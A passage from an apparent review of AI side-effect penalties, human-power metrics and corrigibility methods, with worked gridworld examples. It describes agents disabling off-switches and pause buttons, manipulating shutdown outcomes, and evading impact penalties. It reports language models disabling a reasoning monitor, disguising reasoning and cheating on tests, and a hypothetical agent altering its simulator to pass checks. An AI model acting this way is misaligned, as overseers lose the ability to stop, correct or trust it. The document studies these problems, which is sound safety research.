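To explain the 96%, Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant inferring the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The assistant maximizing empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to freeze the bystander. How much harm the extra abilities did therefore depended on the assistant's objective.

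Some of these results depend on the baseline. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant leaves the box there because moving it wouldn't help the user. This counts as disempowerment because the baseline is an assistant acting at random, which would sometimes move the box. If the baseline were an assistant that did nothing, the bystander would have lost nothing.

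One agent can also restrict another by pursuing its own influence. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes two simulated bodies joined by a tendon, each maximizing its empowerment, or influence over its own angle. If one is much stronger, it tends to reach the upright position and stay there, and the tendon then holds the weaker one back. When one body instead maximized the other's empowerment, the other could keep a high level of control even with little strength.

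Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new reward raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user achieved fewer of their goals as a result. The researchers weighted both people equally but note that no weighting is obviously correct.

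### Measuring a person's power in bits

Heitzig and Potham offer answers to both problems, the useless switches and the weighting of different people. They begin with goals. A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the caretaker is inside the storeroom. A person's capability for goal g is the discounted chance that they would reach it if they pursued it:

C(s, g) = 1 if the goal already holds in state s, and otherwise γ × (expected C(next state, g))

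The expectation uses the robot's own policy and its model of how a person with that goal would act, including the mistakes they would make. The robot doesn't try to guess which goal the person actually has. It computes the capability for every goal on a long list and combines the results into the person's power, in bits:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over all goals g

The parameter ζ sets how strongly the measure favours reliable options. Heitzig and Potham recommend ζ = 2. Suppose a person has four possible goals and there is no discounting.

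| Situation | Chance of attaining each goal | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person can have any goal for certain | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Each goal is a coin toss | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 0 bits |
| One outcome happens whatever the person does | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Pure chance picks the outcome | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | ¼ | −2 bits |

With ζ = 1, the four coin tosses would be worth 1 bit, the same as two certain goals. With ζ = 2, two certain goals are still worth 1 bit but the coin tosses are worth nothing, so the robot has a reason to make people's options more dependable. One of Heitzig and Potham's arguments for 2 is the symmetry between the first and last rows, where full control is worth 2 bits and being entirely at the mercy of chance is worth −2. (Their 2026 paper also requires the person's current situation to count as an attained goal, which keeps power from falling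 below 0. The table leaves that goal out.)

The switch board from the earlier example adds nothing to this measure, because none of the person's goals involves a switch. But a person who can attain k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, which gives the same ranking as Pattanaik and Xu's count, so near-duplicates in the list of goals cause the same problem as before. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the results can be distorted if some goals appear in many more variations than others, and that someone could manipulate the list. Krakovna and colleagues' objection to empowerment also applies, because the sum doesn't depend on which goals are attainable. If the robot takes away one goal the person could attain for certain and supplies another, the person's power stays the same, even if the lost goal was the one they cared about.

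### Adding up power across people

To combine the power of different people, Heitzig and Potham use

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I(s)), summed over all people

A person's term in the sum shrinks toward zero as their power grows, so the robot gains most by helping the least powerful. The parameter ξ sets how strong this effect is.

With ξ = 1, suppose the caretaker and a colleague each have 1 bit of power, meaning each can choose between two goals they are certain to reach. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1, so P = 0. If the robot takes away the caretaker's choice, the caretaker's term rises from ½ to 1, so the total exceeds 1 and P is negative, however much power the colleague gains. Heitzig and Potham (2025) chose ξ = 1 in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* to protect a person's last binary choice in this way.

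The protection weakens as more people benefit. With two colleagues, the sum starts at 1.5. If the caretaker loses the choice and both colleagues go from 1 bit to more than 2, the sum falls below 1.5 and P rises, so the robot would make the trade. The 2026 paper shows that no gain to k other people can make up for the loss if k ≤ 2^ξ − 1. To protect one person's last choice against the gains of eight billion others, ξ would have to be about 33, and the robot would then disregard almost everyone except the least powerful.

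The full objective also adds up people's power over time, and favours a steady level over one that swings between extremes. The robot chooses better actions more often but doesn't always choose the best one, because Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power. The objective rewards the robot for increasing people's options, but they also describe a version that works as a limit, where the robot could pursue another task as long as its actions weren't expected to reduce people's power in the long run.

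### What such a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham work out the robot's behaviour in several small models. A robot that maximized empowerment would offer people as many choices as possible. Their robot takes into account that people make more mistakes when they have more choices. With ζ = 2, the best number of choices is about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably the person picks what they want. For β = 2, that is about six.

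The robot also sometimes asks people to confirm an order. For a person who makes a mistake 10% of the time and has a discount factor of 0.99, the formula gives a capability of about 0.89 if the robot obeys at once and 0.96 if it first asks for confirmation. A second confirmation would reduce the capability slightly because of the added delay.

The 2025 paper includes one experiment, in a small gridworld with a robot and a single person behind a locked door. The robot's only information about the person's goals was that they might want to reach any open square. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. With only one person, the experiment couldn't test how the objective divides power between people.

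Some of the other incentives are less welcome. The robot would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would usually, but not always, leave a pause button working. In one of Heitzig and Potham's simulations, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. Being able to pause the robot adds one bit to the person's power, but an actual pause removes ten, so the robot disables the button if it expects the person to press it on more than about one step in eleven.

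Heitzig and Potham also concede that the robot might:

- give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if this helps them coordinate
- gain more power for itself than it gives to people, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand
- shift power from one person to another, or from one period to another.

Heitzig and Potham write that it isn't clear whether these effects are undesirable, since the robot would cause them only when they increase people's total power. But the robot acts on its own estimate of that power. If its model of the world exaggerates how much it helps people, it will overestimate what they would lose by pausing it and be more likely to disable the button. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in the model could lead to "wishful thinking", and they call for independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail. They also suggest making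 the robot assume a small chance that it will break down or turn against people, which would give it a reason not to let them become too dependent on it.

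## How does each kind of penalty treat shutdown and correction?

Heitzig and Potham's robot would disable its off-switch if it judged that people would lose too much by switching it off. Most agents would have a simpler reason to disable theirs, which is that they collect no more reward after shutdown. Designers can penalize the agent for disabling the switch (an outcome penalty), penalize the change in what the agent or its overseers are able to do (a capability penalty), or design the reward so that the agent has nothing to gain or lose from shutdown.

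### Penalizing the agent for disabling the switch

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes an agent trying to reach a target in a gridworld. On the way, it has to cross a square where it may receive a request to shut down. A button elsewhere in the grid blocks these requests. Without a penalty, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses any request. If the designer penalizes refusals, the agent first detours to press the button. If the designer instead rewards the agent for accepting requests, it walks back over the square to trigger one.

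The designer could penalize pressing the button too, but in a more complicated world there may be unforeseen ways to block a request. In *Corrigibility*, the paper that introduced the term, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue that even a long list of penalties is the wrong approach, which they compare to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. An agent that wants to keep its goal will search for ways to influence people that don't meet the designer's definition of deception. They think it is unwise to build an agent that runs this search, even if the search will probably fail.

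It is also hard to make the penalty large enough. Suppose an agent loses 100 if it breaks its off-switch. An action with a 1% chance of breaking the switch has an expected penalty of only 1, so the agent will take the action if it adds 2 to the task reward. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on AI agent governance, cites a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any task reward to rule out disobedience completely. Designers can achieve this by ranking obedience above the task, as *Core Safety Values* does with access to the off-switch. But Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that puts protecting its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

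### The off-switch gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested capability penalties in a gridworld called Correction. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, but the run ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off-switch. It can't reach the goal in two steps, so the best outcome is that it leaves the switch alone and earns nothing. Krakovna and colleagues tested their own penalties in the same gridworld.

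| Penalty | Baseline | Krakovna and colleagues | Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | disables |
| Losses only | Starting state | leaves alone | – |
| Losses only | Inaction | disables | disables |
| Losses only | Stepwise inaction | – | disables |
| Losses and gains | Starting state | leaves alone | disables |
| Losses and gains | Inaction | leaves alone | leaves alone |
| Losses and gains, with planning | Stepwise inaction | – | leaves alone |
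| Losses and gains, model-free | Stepwise inaction | – | disables |

In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, relative reachability and attainable utility gave the same results. With the inaction baseline, the results depended on whether the penalty counted gains as well as losses. An agent that does nothing is shut down and can't achieve anything afterward, so its attainable utilities in the baseline are 0. Disabling the off switch can only raise them, so only an absolute penalty, which counts gains, applies to disabling it.

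The two studies' results differ for the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that their agents left the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible. The penalty weight, λ, may also explain the difference. Krakovna and colleagues tuned it for each penalty, while Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1.

These results also depend on how the gridworld represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that the pattern they found with the inaction baseline doesn't hold in another gridworld, Safe Interruptibility, where an interrupted agent gets stuck but the run continues.

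### A penalty of 1 instead of 250

The model-free agent disables the switch even though its penalty counts gains. To explain why, Turner and colleagues use a single auxiliary reward function that gives the agent 1 for every step it is still running. With their discount factor of 0.996, an agent that disables the switch and runs forever collects 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250, while one that has shut down collects nothing, so the penalty for disabling the switch should be 250.

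But the model-free agent compares disabling the switch now with doing nothing for just one step. After that step, it still has time to disable the switch and keep running. Turner and colleagues put the value of doing nothing first at 0.996 × 250 = 249, so the penalty is only 1. (One could argue that it should be 0, since an agent that waits one step and then disables the switch never stops running.)

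The planning agent uses inaction rollouts instead, so it compares a future in which it is still running with one in which it has shut down. Its penalty is therefore about 250.

In a rough calculation with λ = 0.67 and AUP's scaling, which divides by 249 here, the penalty for disabling the switch is about 0.003 for the model-free agent and about 0.67 for the planning agent. Reaching the goal adds another 0.67 for either agent because it ends the run. The model-free agent disables the switch because its total penalty of about 0.67 is less than the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The planning agent's total would be about 1.34, so it leaves the switch alone. With λ above 1, the model-free agent also leaves the switch alone, but only because the penalty for finishing the task then exceeds the reward.

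Even with planning, AUP protects the switch only in some situations. In Correction, the agent is about to shut down, so shutdown is part of the baseline. If nobody plans to press the switch yet, the agent keeps running in the baseline and could disable the switch later. Disabling it now would hardly change the attainable utilities, so the penalty would be small.

AUP can penalize a robot for obeying a person's request to turn itself off. If the robot did nothing, it would keep running, so turning itself off removes all of its attainable utility. The scaled penalty is 1, the same as for ending the run by finishing a task.

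### Utility indifference

A designer can try to make the agent indifferent to shutdown instead of using a penalty. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an early version of this idea, with the example of a person ready to blow up an AI if it misbehaves. A clever AI might take control of the detonator unless it doesn't care whether the explosives go off.

Soares and colleagues study a simple case in which an agent acts, people press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. A utility function U_N describes the task, and another, U_S, rewards shutting down. The agent maximizes U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. The difficulty is deciding how much U_S should reward shutting down.

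Suppose the task is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance somebody will press the button. The agent could block the button, but this would reduce the task's value to 9.

- If shutting down is worth 2, the agent expects (10 + 2)/2 = 6 if it leaves the button alone, so it blocks the button to get 9.
- If shutting down is worth 20, the agent expects 15 if it leaves the button alone, but it can get 20 by making sure that somebody presses it, perhaps by behaving badly.
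- If shutting down is worth 10, the agent expects 10 whether or not anybody presses the button, so it has no reason to interfere.

The right value changes as the agent's prospects change, so utility indifference adds a correction that depends on the agent's first action, a₁:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

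The correction makes the expected utility the same whether or not somebody presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent shuts down when somebody presses it, and that the agent won't accept even a small loss on the task to make a press more or less likely.

The same property causes the first known failure. The agent won't accept even a small loss on the task to make sure shutdown works. If it writes software to control heavy machinery, for example, it won't make any extra effort to make the machines stop when somebody presses the button. The correction would cancel out even a huge penalty for this in U_S.

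The second failure is that the agent may "manage the news". Suppose it will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected utility if the button isn't pressed is 10. The correction gives the agent the same amount when the arm presses the button, so the agent expects 10 either way and builds the arm.

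*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyses a later version by Taylor called causal indifference. The agent considers one world in which people ask it to shut down and another in which they don't, and ignores its own influence on which one occurs. The arm no longer helps, because the coin is still fair in the world where the button isn't pressed. The agent also has a reason to keep shutdown working, since it has to do well in both worlds. But it has no reason to give people the information they need to decide when to shut it down.

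Both versions of indifference change how much the agent values shutdown, without measuring what the agent does to the switch or what people can still do.

### No preference between short and long runs

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) shows why indifference is hard to achieve. Under certain assumptions about how an agent makes choices, an agent that prefers the shutdown button unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to make them press it. Agents that distinguish between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one preference or the other. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to control the button later.

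Thornley proposes training agents to have *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST). The agent can prefer one ten-step run to another, but it has no preference between a ten-step run and a five-step run. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer the longer run if one coin were added to it, while an agent that satisfies POST would still have no preference.

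Suppose there is a 50% chance that people shut a robot down early. It collects 2 coins if they do and 10 if they don't. It can spend one coin to block the switch, which raises its chance of a long run to 95%. An ordinary agent blocks the switch because doing so raises its average from 6 coins to 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 9 = 8.6. Under Thornley's proposal, the agent ignores how likely each length is and compares runs of the same length. Blocking leaves it with 1 coin instead of 2 in a short run and 9 instead of 10 in a long one, so it leaves the switch alone.

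*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes experiments by Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in gridworlds where pressing a button makes the run longer. The reward function encouraged the agents to choose at random between the available run lengths and to collect as many coins as possible for each length. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

Hudson has two objections to Thornley's proposal. The first is that the proposal can make the agent perform worse. The second is that the agent ignores how likely it is to run for any given length of time, so it treats a very small chance of continuing to run after a shutdown command as if it were certain. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that shutdown will fail, the agent might put as much effort into preparing for that case as for any other.

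POST scores neither conduct nor capability. It limits which outcomes the agent can rank against each other.

### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson's own method starts by letting the agent refuse any update to its goal, including shutdown, at no cost. An agent that can simply refuse has no reason to spend effort blocking requests. The second step is to reward the agent as if it had refused, even if it accepts. For an action a in state s, the new reward is

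R_C = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ if the agent accepts updates

R_C = Q(s, a, refuse) if it refuses them

Q is the return the agent could expect under its original goal, and δ is a small bonus. The agent's discount factor is 0, so only the reward for its current action affects its choice, and it receives that reward before carrying the action out.

In the gridworld with the blocking button, suppose the target is worth 10, the detour to the button costs 1, and a shutdown request arrives half the time. With δ = 0.1, the four choices have these values:

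| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |
| Go straight, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |

The transformed agent goes straight to the target and accepts any request. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not a request arrives, so it has no reason to trigger one.

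Hudson proves that the transformation works without reducing performance before a request arrives. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't include preserving itself and that the agent's actions have the same effects whichever goal it has. Blocking updates must also have some downside for the agent, since otherwise it has no reason not to block them. In practice, a neural network would have to estimate Q.

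In a gridworld with authorized and unauthorized shutdown requests, the transformed agent usually blocked only the unauthorized ones, as intended. Agents trained with other methods almost never did. In a second gridworld, where agents picked fruit and could receive a new goal, a large reward for accepting updates worked about as well as the transformation.

Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When prompted to pass the tests and told that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time. When prompted with the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. They still tried to cheat about 92% of the time, so the transformation made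 them accept shutdown without improving the goal itself. This experiment changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show what training on the transformed reward would do.

The transformation doesn't penalize what the agent does or what it could do. The bonus δ rewards a choice the agent makes, but it can be tiny because the agent gains nothing by refusing.

### Measuring people's ability to correct the agent

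These methods all change the agent's incentives. Another approach defines corrigibility by what people can do while the agent is running, which makes it a matter of capability.

In 2020, Turner proposed a condition called *non-obstruction*, which requires that for each goal in some set that people might have, they can do at least as well with the AI switched on as with it off. This measures people's ability to achieve their goals, given what the AI will actually do. An AI can meet the condition without accepting correction, for example by hiding and doing nothing. Turner argues for corrigibility on the grounds that designers can't be sure in advance that an AI won't get in the way, so people need to be able to change it.

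Carey and Everitt relate this to a stricter property, *shutdown instructability*, which has three parts:

- **Obedience:** the agent would shut down if a person asked it to.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse for them.
- **Caution:** shutting the agent down wouldn't leave the person worse off than some neutral level, on average.

Without caution, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to non-obstruction, as long as the person stays vigilant when their goals change.

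One example is a chatbot that manipulates a user, works out from the user's reaction whether the conversation is helping them, and then does the opposite of what they ask. It shuts down whenever it should, so it serves the user's current values. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot would be worse than no chatbot.

Carey and Everitt also define a weaker form of obedience, which requires only that the agent never actually disobeys a request. This form depends only on what the agent does, whereas full obedience also covers how the agent would respond to requests that the person never makes.

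Carey and Everitt propose training an agent to have all three properties by treating them as constraints on the task. But vigilance and caution depend on what is good for the person, and a designer who could specify that would have little need for corrections. Carey and Everitt suggest that AUP or the future-task reward might encourage caution without that specification, by making the agent's effects small or reversible.

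Turner's *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021) measures people's control over the agent itself by applying empowerment to the agent's policy. The score is how much information people's current choices can carry about the policy the agent will have later. An agent scores 2 bits if people can reliably install any of four policies, and 0 if it disables the terminal they use to change its policy.

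Turner offers this as a way to measure one aspect of corrigibility, not as a solution. An agent that always adopts the opposite of the policy people ask for could score as highly as an obedient one. So could an agent that receives a person's instructions, kills the person, and then changes its policy as instructed.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes giving an AI the single goal of helping a particular person or group, called the principal, to understand, correct and control it. The AI would do other tasks only because the principal asked. This goal rewards one capability, the principal's power over the AI, whereas Heitzig and Potham's metric covers people's power to achieve goals of any kind.

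Potham and Harms argue that an AI whose only goal is to be corrigible has no reason to resist correction. They also suggest that corrigibility could reinforce itself, because an AI that is roughly corrigible would want to become better at helping its principal correct it.

Their examples show how such an AI should behave. If it sees an open fridge, it closes the door and tells the principal, because the principal can warm the food later but can't save spoiled food. If the principal tells it to throw away everything in the pantry, it shouldn't donate the unexpired cans to a food bank, because that would be pursuing its own goal.

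Potham and Harms present a research plan without experimental results. They expect the AI to obey a shutdown command immediately, but they don't give a formula that would guarantee this. A simple reward for the principal's power might not be enough, because shutting down a helpful AI can also reduce that power.

Such an AI would also be only as safe as its principal. In one of their examples, an AI's refusal to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust counts as a failure of corrigibility. To limit misuse, they propose certifying principals and blocking some harmful actions whatever the principal says, which would again require a list of forbidden conduct.

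## How can an agent score well on each penalty and still do harm?

Any penalty covers only what its designers chose to measure. If a harmful plan and a harmless one incur the same penalty, the agent takes whichever earns more task reward. Researchers have studied the resulting failures mostly through proofs and invented examples, with very few experiments.

### Harms that nobody listed

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a robot whose objective includes only some of the things people care about. The model assumes that people want more of everything but resources are limited. The paper proves that if the robot's optimization settles at a final state, everything left out of the objective is at its lowest possible level. If something left out were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something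 included.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. Well-being is especially hard to measure, and the designers include only revenue and engagement in the objective.

Suppose the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and can't go below 0. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. The total then falls, and the system finishes at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1.

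An outcome penalty adds to the list of things the objective counts. If the designers add diversity to the objective, the system finishes with about 5.8 each of revenue, engagement and diversity, but well-being still falls to 0. The theorem assumes that the agent pushes its objective to the limit and that everything competes for the same resources. The result is therefore more worrying for an agent that could use almost anything than for a delivery robot, which has no use for most of what is in the building.

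Even a complete list of what people care about may not be enough, because it doesn't specify how the agent trades one item against another. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to agents whose objectives include every attribute people care about, and finds conditions under which those objectives can still be catastrophic. In the paper's simpler example, the agent's objective ranks highest the state that people rank lowest. The probabilities of different states fluctuate under weak optimization, but under strong optimization the agent almost always picks the state people rank lowest.

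### Harms that come too late to count

Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. If the designers stop scoring at the end of the month, a blackout the following month does not lower the agent's score.

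Discounting can have nearly the same effect without any cut-off. Suppose the delivery robot cracks a water pipe in the hall instead of breaking a vase, and the resulting flood does 100 times as much damage as a broken vase. With λ = 3, the undiscounted penalty is 300. But if the pipe bursts 60 moves after the robot sets out, the penalty is only 300 × 0.9⁶⁰ ≈ 0.54. The hall route is then worth 7.56 and the yard route 6.56, so the robot still prefers the hall.

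Capability penalties can also miss late harm if they measure ability over a limited period. In the 2018 forum post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner describes "impact shunting", in which an agent uses some mechanism to delay its impact until that period is over. The penalty also covers less of the future as the end approaches, so the agent might save its most disruptive actions for last.

### Harms that pass through other people

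If a penalty counts only the changes an agent makes itself, the agent can avoid it by getting someone else to cause the damage. The delivery robot might park its trolley so that the caretaker has to squeeze past the vase and risks knocking it over. A coding agent penalized for deleting files might tell the user to run a cleanup command, and the log would show that the user deleted them.

A penalty that counts every change, whoever makes it, gives the agent a reason to interfere with people. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure depends on whether the agent's presence makes an event more likely, not on who is to blame. This handles the trolley example if the agent can predict what the caretaker would otherwise have done. But the measure also penalizes good advice, such as a warning that leads a user to change a stolen password.

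AUP doesn't depend on blame either. It penalizes the robot for losing the ability to achieve a goal that needs an intact vase, even if the caretaker knocked the vase over, as long as the robot's model predicted the accident.

### Power in reserve

An outcome penalty doesn't penalize the robot for having the master key until the robot misuses it. Suppose emptying the storeroom would earn the robot 2 and incur a penalty of 3, so it leaves the storeroom alone. But the penalty depends on a camera that fails one day in a hundred, and the robot can tell when it fails. On those days, a robot with the key can empty the storeroom and earn 2 without a penalty.

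The key is therefore worth 0.02 a day on average, or about 0.2 in total with a daily discount factor of 0.9, so the robot has reason to pick it up if it loses no reward by doing so. The robot then has a perfect record until the camera fails or the contents of the storeroom become worth more than 3.

A capability penalty applies when the robot picks up the key, and here any penalty above 0.2 would stop it. But the measure of capability has to reflect how much the new ability matters. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a button that cuts the power to a million houses. Since the agent can only press it or not, the button counts as at most one bit of empowerment, the same as a switch for a single lamp.

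### The auxiliary loophole

AUP has a related weakness. An agent might become much better at its own goal while its ability to achieve the auxiliary goals stays the same. In 2020, Turner illustrated this with the auxiliary function from the off-switch example, which gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step it is still running. This reward is normally a good measure of power, because an agent that gains resources or escapes shutdown can keep running longer.

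But suppose the agent builds a machine that monitors its behaviour. If the agent starts pursuing the auxiliary goal, the machine limits it to the running time it could have achieved before. The numbers below are for a delivery robot that takes over a city's transport system, with λ = 1.

| | Do nothing | Take over | Take over, with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries it could make | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
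| Steps it could keep running | 50 | 90 | 50 |
| Scaled penalty | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The penalty depends on the best policy for staying switched on. The robot was never going to follow it, so it can sabotage that policy without giving up anything it wants.

The machine is far-fetched, but an agent might get a similar result by committing its power to one use in advance. One critic of AUP imagined an agent that gives its operator a program and then persuades the operator to run it. Getting the operator to run this one program helps only with the agent's own goal, whereas gaining the operator's general trust would help with almost any goal. Turner doubted that the agent could persuade the operator without also becoming better able to achieve other goals. The critic replied that the program could be designed to keep the agent's ability to achieve those goals the same.

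Turner's 2018 post includes a theorem that an agent can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve some other goal. A penalty can still miss a gain in power, because the theorem covers every goal a computer could represent, while a designer has to use a short list. That list may leave out the goals the agent has become more or less able to achieve. The theorem also doesn't show that a large gain in power leads to a large penalty.

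In the same post, Turner suggests a separate check, called intent verification, that penalizes any action that doesn't bring the agent closer to its goal than doing nothing would. Building a machine just to fool the penalty would fail this check, but so would stepping aside to let the caretaker pass. Turner acknowledged that the check might be too strict.

### Turner's repaired penalty

In 2020, Turner proposed closing the loophole by changing the penalty itself. With one auxiliary function, the original is

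λ × |Q*_aux(s, a) − Q*_aux(s, ∅)| / Q*_aux(s, ∅)

Turner made four changes:

1. Use the agent's own task reward, R, as the auxiliary function. The agent can't become better at R while its measured ability at R stays level.
2. Ignore the immediate reward and compare only the values of the next states. Otherwise the agent incurs a penalty for earning reward, even if it gains no power.
3. Divide by V*(s) − Q*(s, ∅), which is what the agent loses by waiting one step. Under the old scaling, the penalty shrank as the agent became more powerful. Turner thought the last small gains in ability would probably require taking power from people, so they should count heavily.
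4. Count only increases. A cautious agent often passes up opportunities for reward, and Turner didn't want to penalize it for that.

The result is

λ × max(E[V*(next state after a)] − E[V*(next state after ∅)], 0) / (V*(s) − Q*(s, ∅))

If the denominator is 0, doing nothing is already optimal, so the agent does nothing.

The delivery robot's three-move trip shows what each change does. The robot gets a reward of 10 on the last move, γ is 0.9, and λ is 1.

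| Version of the penalty | First move | Last move |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Immediate reward ignored | 0.12 | 1.11 |
| Rescaled | 1.11 | 10.00 |
| Increases only | 1.11 | 0 |

Delivering the parcel uses up the only reward available, so the second and third versions penalize it heavily as a loss of ability. The final version removes that penalty.

Turner tested the repaired penalty in Correction, the gridworld with the off-switch. The agent disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, compared with 1 or less for the original model-free agent.

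### Plans whose reward comes later

The first move of the delivery still incurs a penalty of 1.11, or 1/γ, although it only brings the robot closer to the door. Being closer makes the robot more able to collect its reward, and the repaired penalty counts this as a gain in power.

With λ = 3, the first two moves of the trip incur penalties of 3.33 and, after discounting, 3.00. The delivery is worth 8.10, so the robot still gains 1.77 overall. If the door were four moves away, the trip would be no more dangerous, but the delivery would be worth 7.29 and the penalties would add up to 9.03, so the robot would stay where it is.

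The problem also arises without the new scaling. A critic analyzed the penalty with a constant denominator, in a predictable world that stays the same when the agent does nothing. If the task reward depends only on the state, the penalty is equivalent to subtracting a fixed multiple of V*(s) at every step. This penalizes the agent for being in a good position, whether or not it has gained power over anyone.

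Another reader described a paperclip-making agent that, in the next time step, can only begin to move its arm toward the wire. Designers could reward it for moving its arm, but then they would have to work out the useful steps themselves, and the agent might do little more than imitate a person. Turner agreed that the formula penalizes an agent for moving toward its objective, and called this weird.

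The formula can also assign no penalty to a harmful action whose reward is immediate, because it ignores immediate reward.

### Does V* limit the agent's power?

The agent maximizes the penalized reward, R_AUP, rather than R itself. This could reopen the loophole if the agent became much better at collecting R_AUP while its ability at R stayed level. Turner argued that it can't. The penalty is never negative, so no policy collects more R_AUP than R. The same must be true of the best policies:

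V*_AUP(s) ≤ V*_R(s)

The inequality is correct, but it gives only an upper bound on V*_AUP. In the three-move delivery, V*_R is 8.10 and V*_AUP is 1.77. If the robot found a way to avoid the penalties, V*_AUP could more than quadruple without any change in V*_R. Turner noted that V*_AUP could rise this way but didn't think it was a serious problem.

V*_R is also a poor measure of power for a very capable agent, because it already includes everything the agent could do if it tried. If the agent can take over the building, V*_R is high before the agent acts, and each step toward the takeover only brings the reward one step closer. With Turner's scaling, the penalty for such a step is λ/γ, the same as for carrying a parcel one step closer to the door.

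A critic similarly argued that a perfectly rational agent in a predictable world always knows what it can achieve, so it never becomes more able. Turner replied that the idea was to penalize power in the everyday sense, meaning opportunities that someone of roughly human intelligence could notice and use. On that view, gaining a lot of money increases an agent's power even if the agent always knew how to get it, but the formula doesn't capture this.

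### The dispute over the repair

The inequality also doesn't account for what people can do, which was central to Krakovna's objections in a forum discussion of the proposal. Side-effect penalties are needed because the agent's reward usually doesn't match what people want, so keeping the agent's ability to achieve its own goal constant is a poor way to protect people's ability to achieve theirs. Krakovna thought a varied set of random auxiliary goals was more likely to cover outcomes that matter.

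Krakovna also argued that the repaired version can't prevent side effects even in principle. For example, suppose a laboratory asks an AI to design new viruses, and one of them escapes and causes a pandemic. If the escape doesn't help the AI design viruses, the AI isn't penalized for it, even though it would be penalized for reading a biology textbook, because that does help.

Krakovna expected the agent to do nothing when λ is high and simply maximize its reward when λ is low. The only test was the off-switch gridworld, which can't show whether there is a useful range in between. Krakovna proposed a test in which an agent can put a strawberry on a plate, do so while also taking over the world, or do nothing. A good penalty should make it choose the first option.

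Turner replied that the repair was for superintelligent agents, and that other methods were better for preventing ordinary side effects. Such an agent would know that breaking vases would get it into trouble, so it would avoid breaking them as long as people had power over it. The priority was therefore to stop it from taking that power from them. Turner added that the alternatives also had a serious flaw, because an agent could evade random auxiliary goals by holding its measured abilities constant. Krakovna was not convinced that a superintelligent agent would do most of its harm by seeking power, since a pandemic or an accidental nuclear war doesn't require anyone to take over.

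Turner also defended the idea behind the formula by arguing that a factory owner can tell a manager to make many paperclips this month without increasing production capacity, and the manager can still plan ahead. A critic asked whether this instruction would allow the manager to repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours, or switch to a steel with fewer defects. The instruction works only if the owner and manager already know what counts as capacity.

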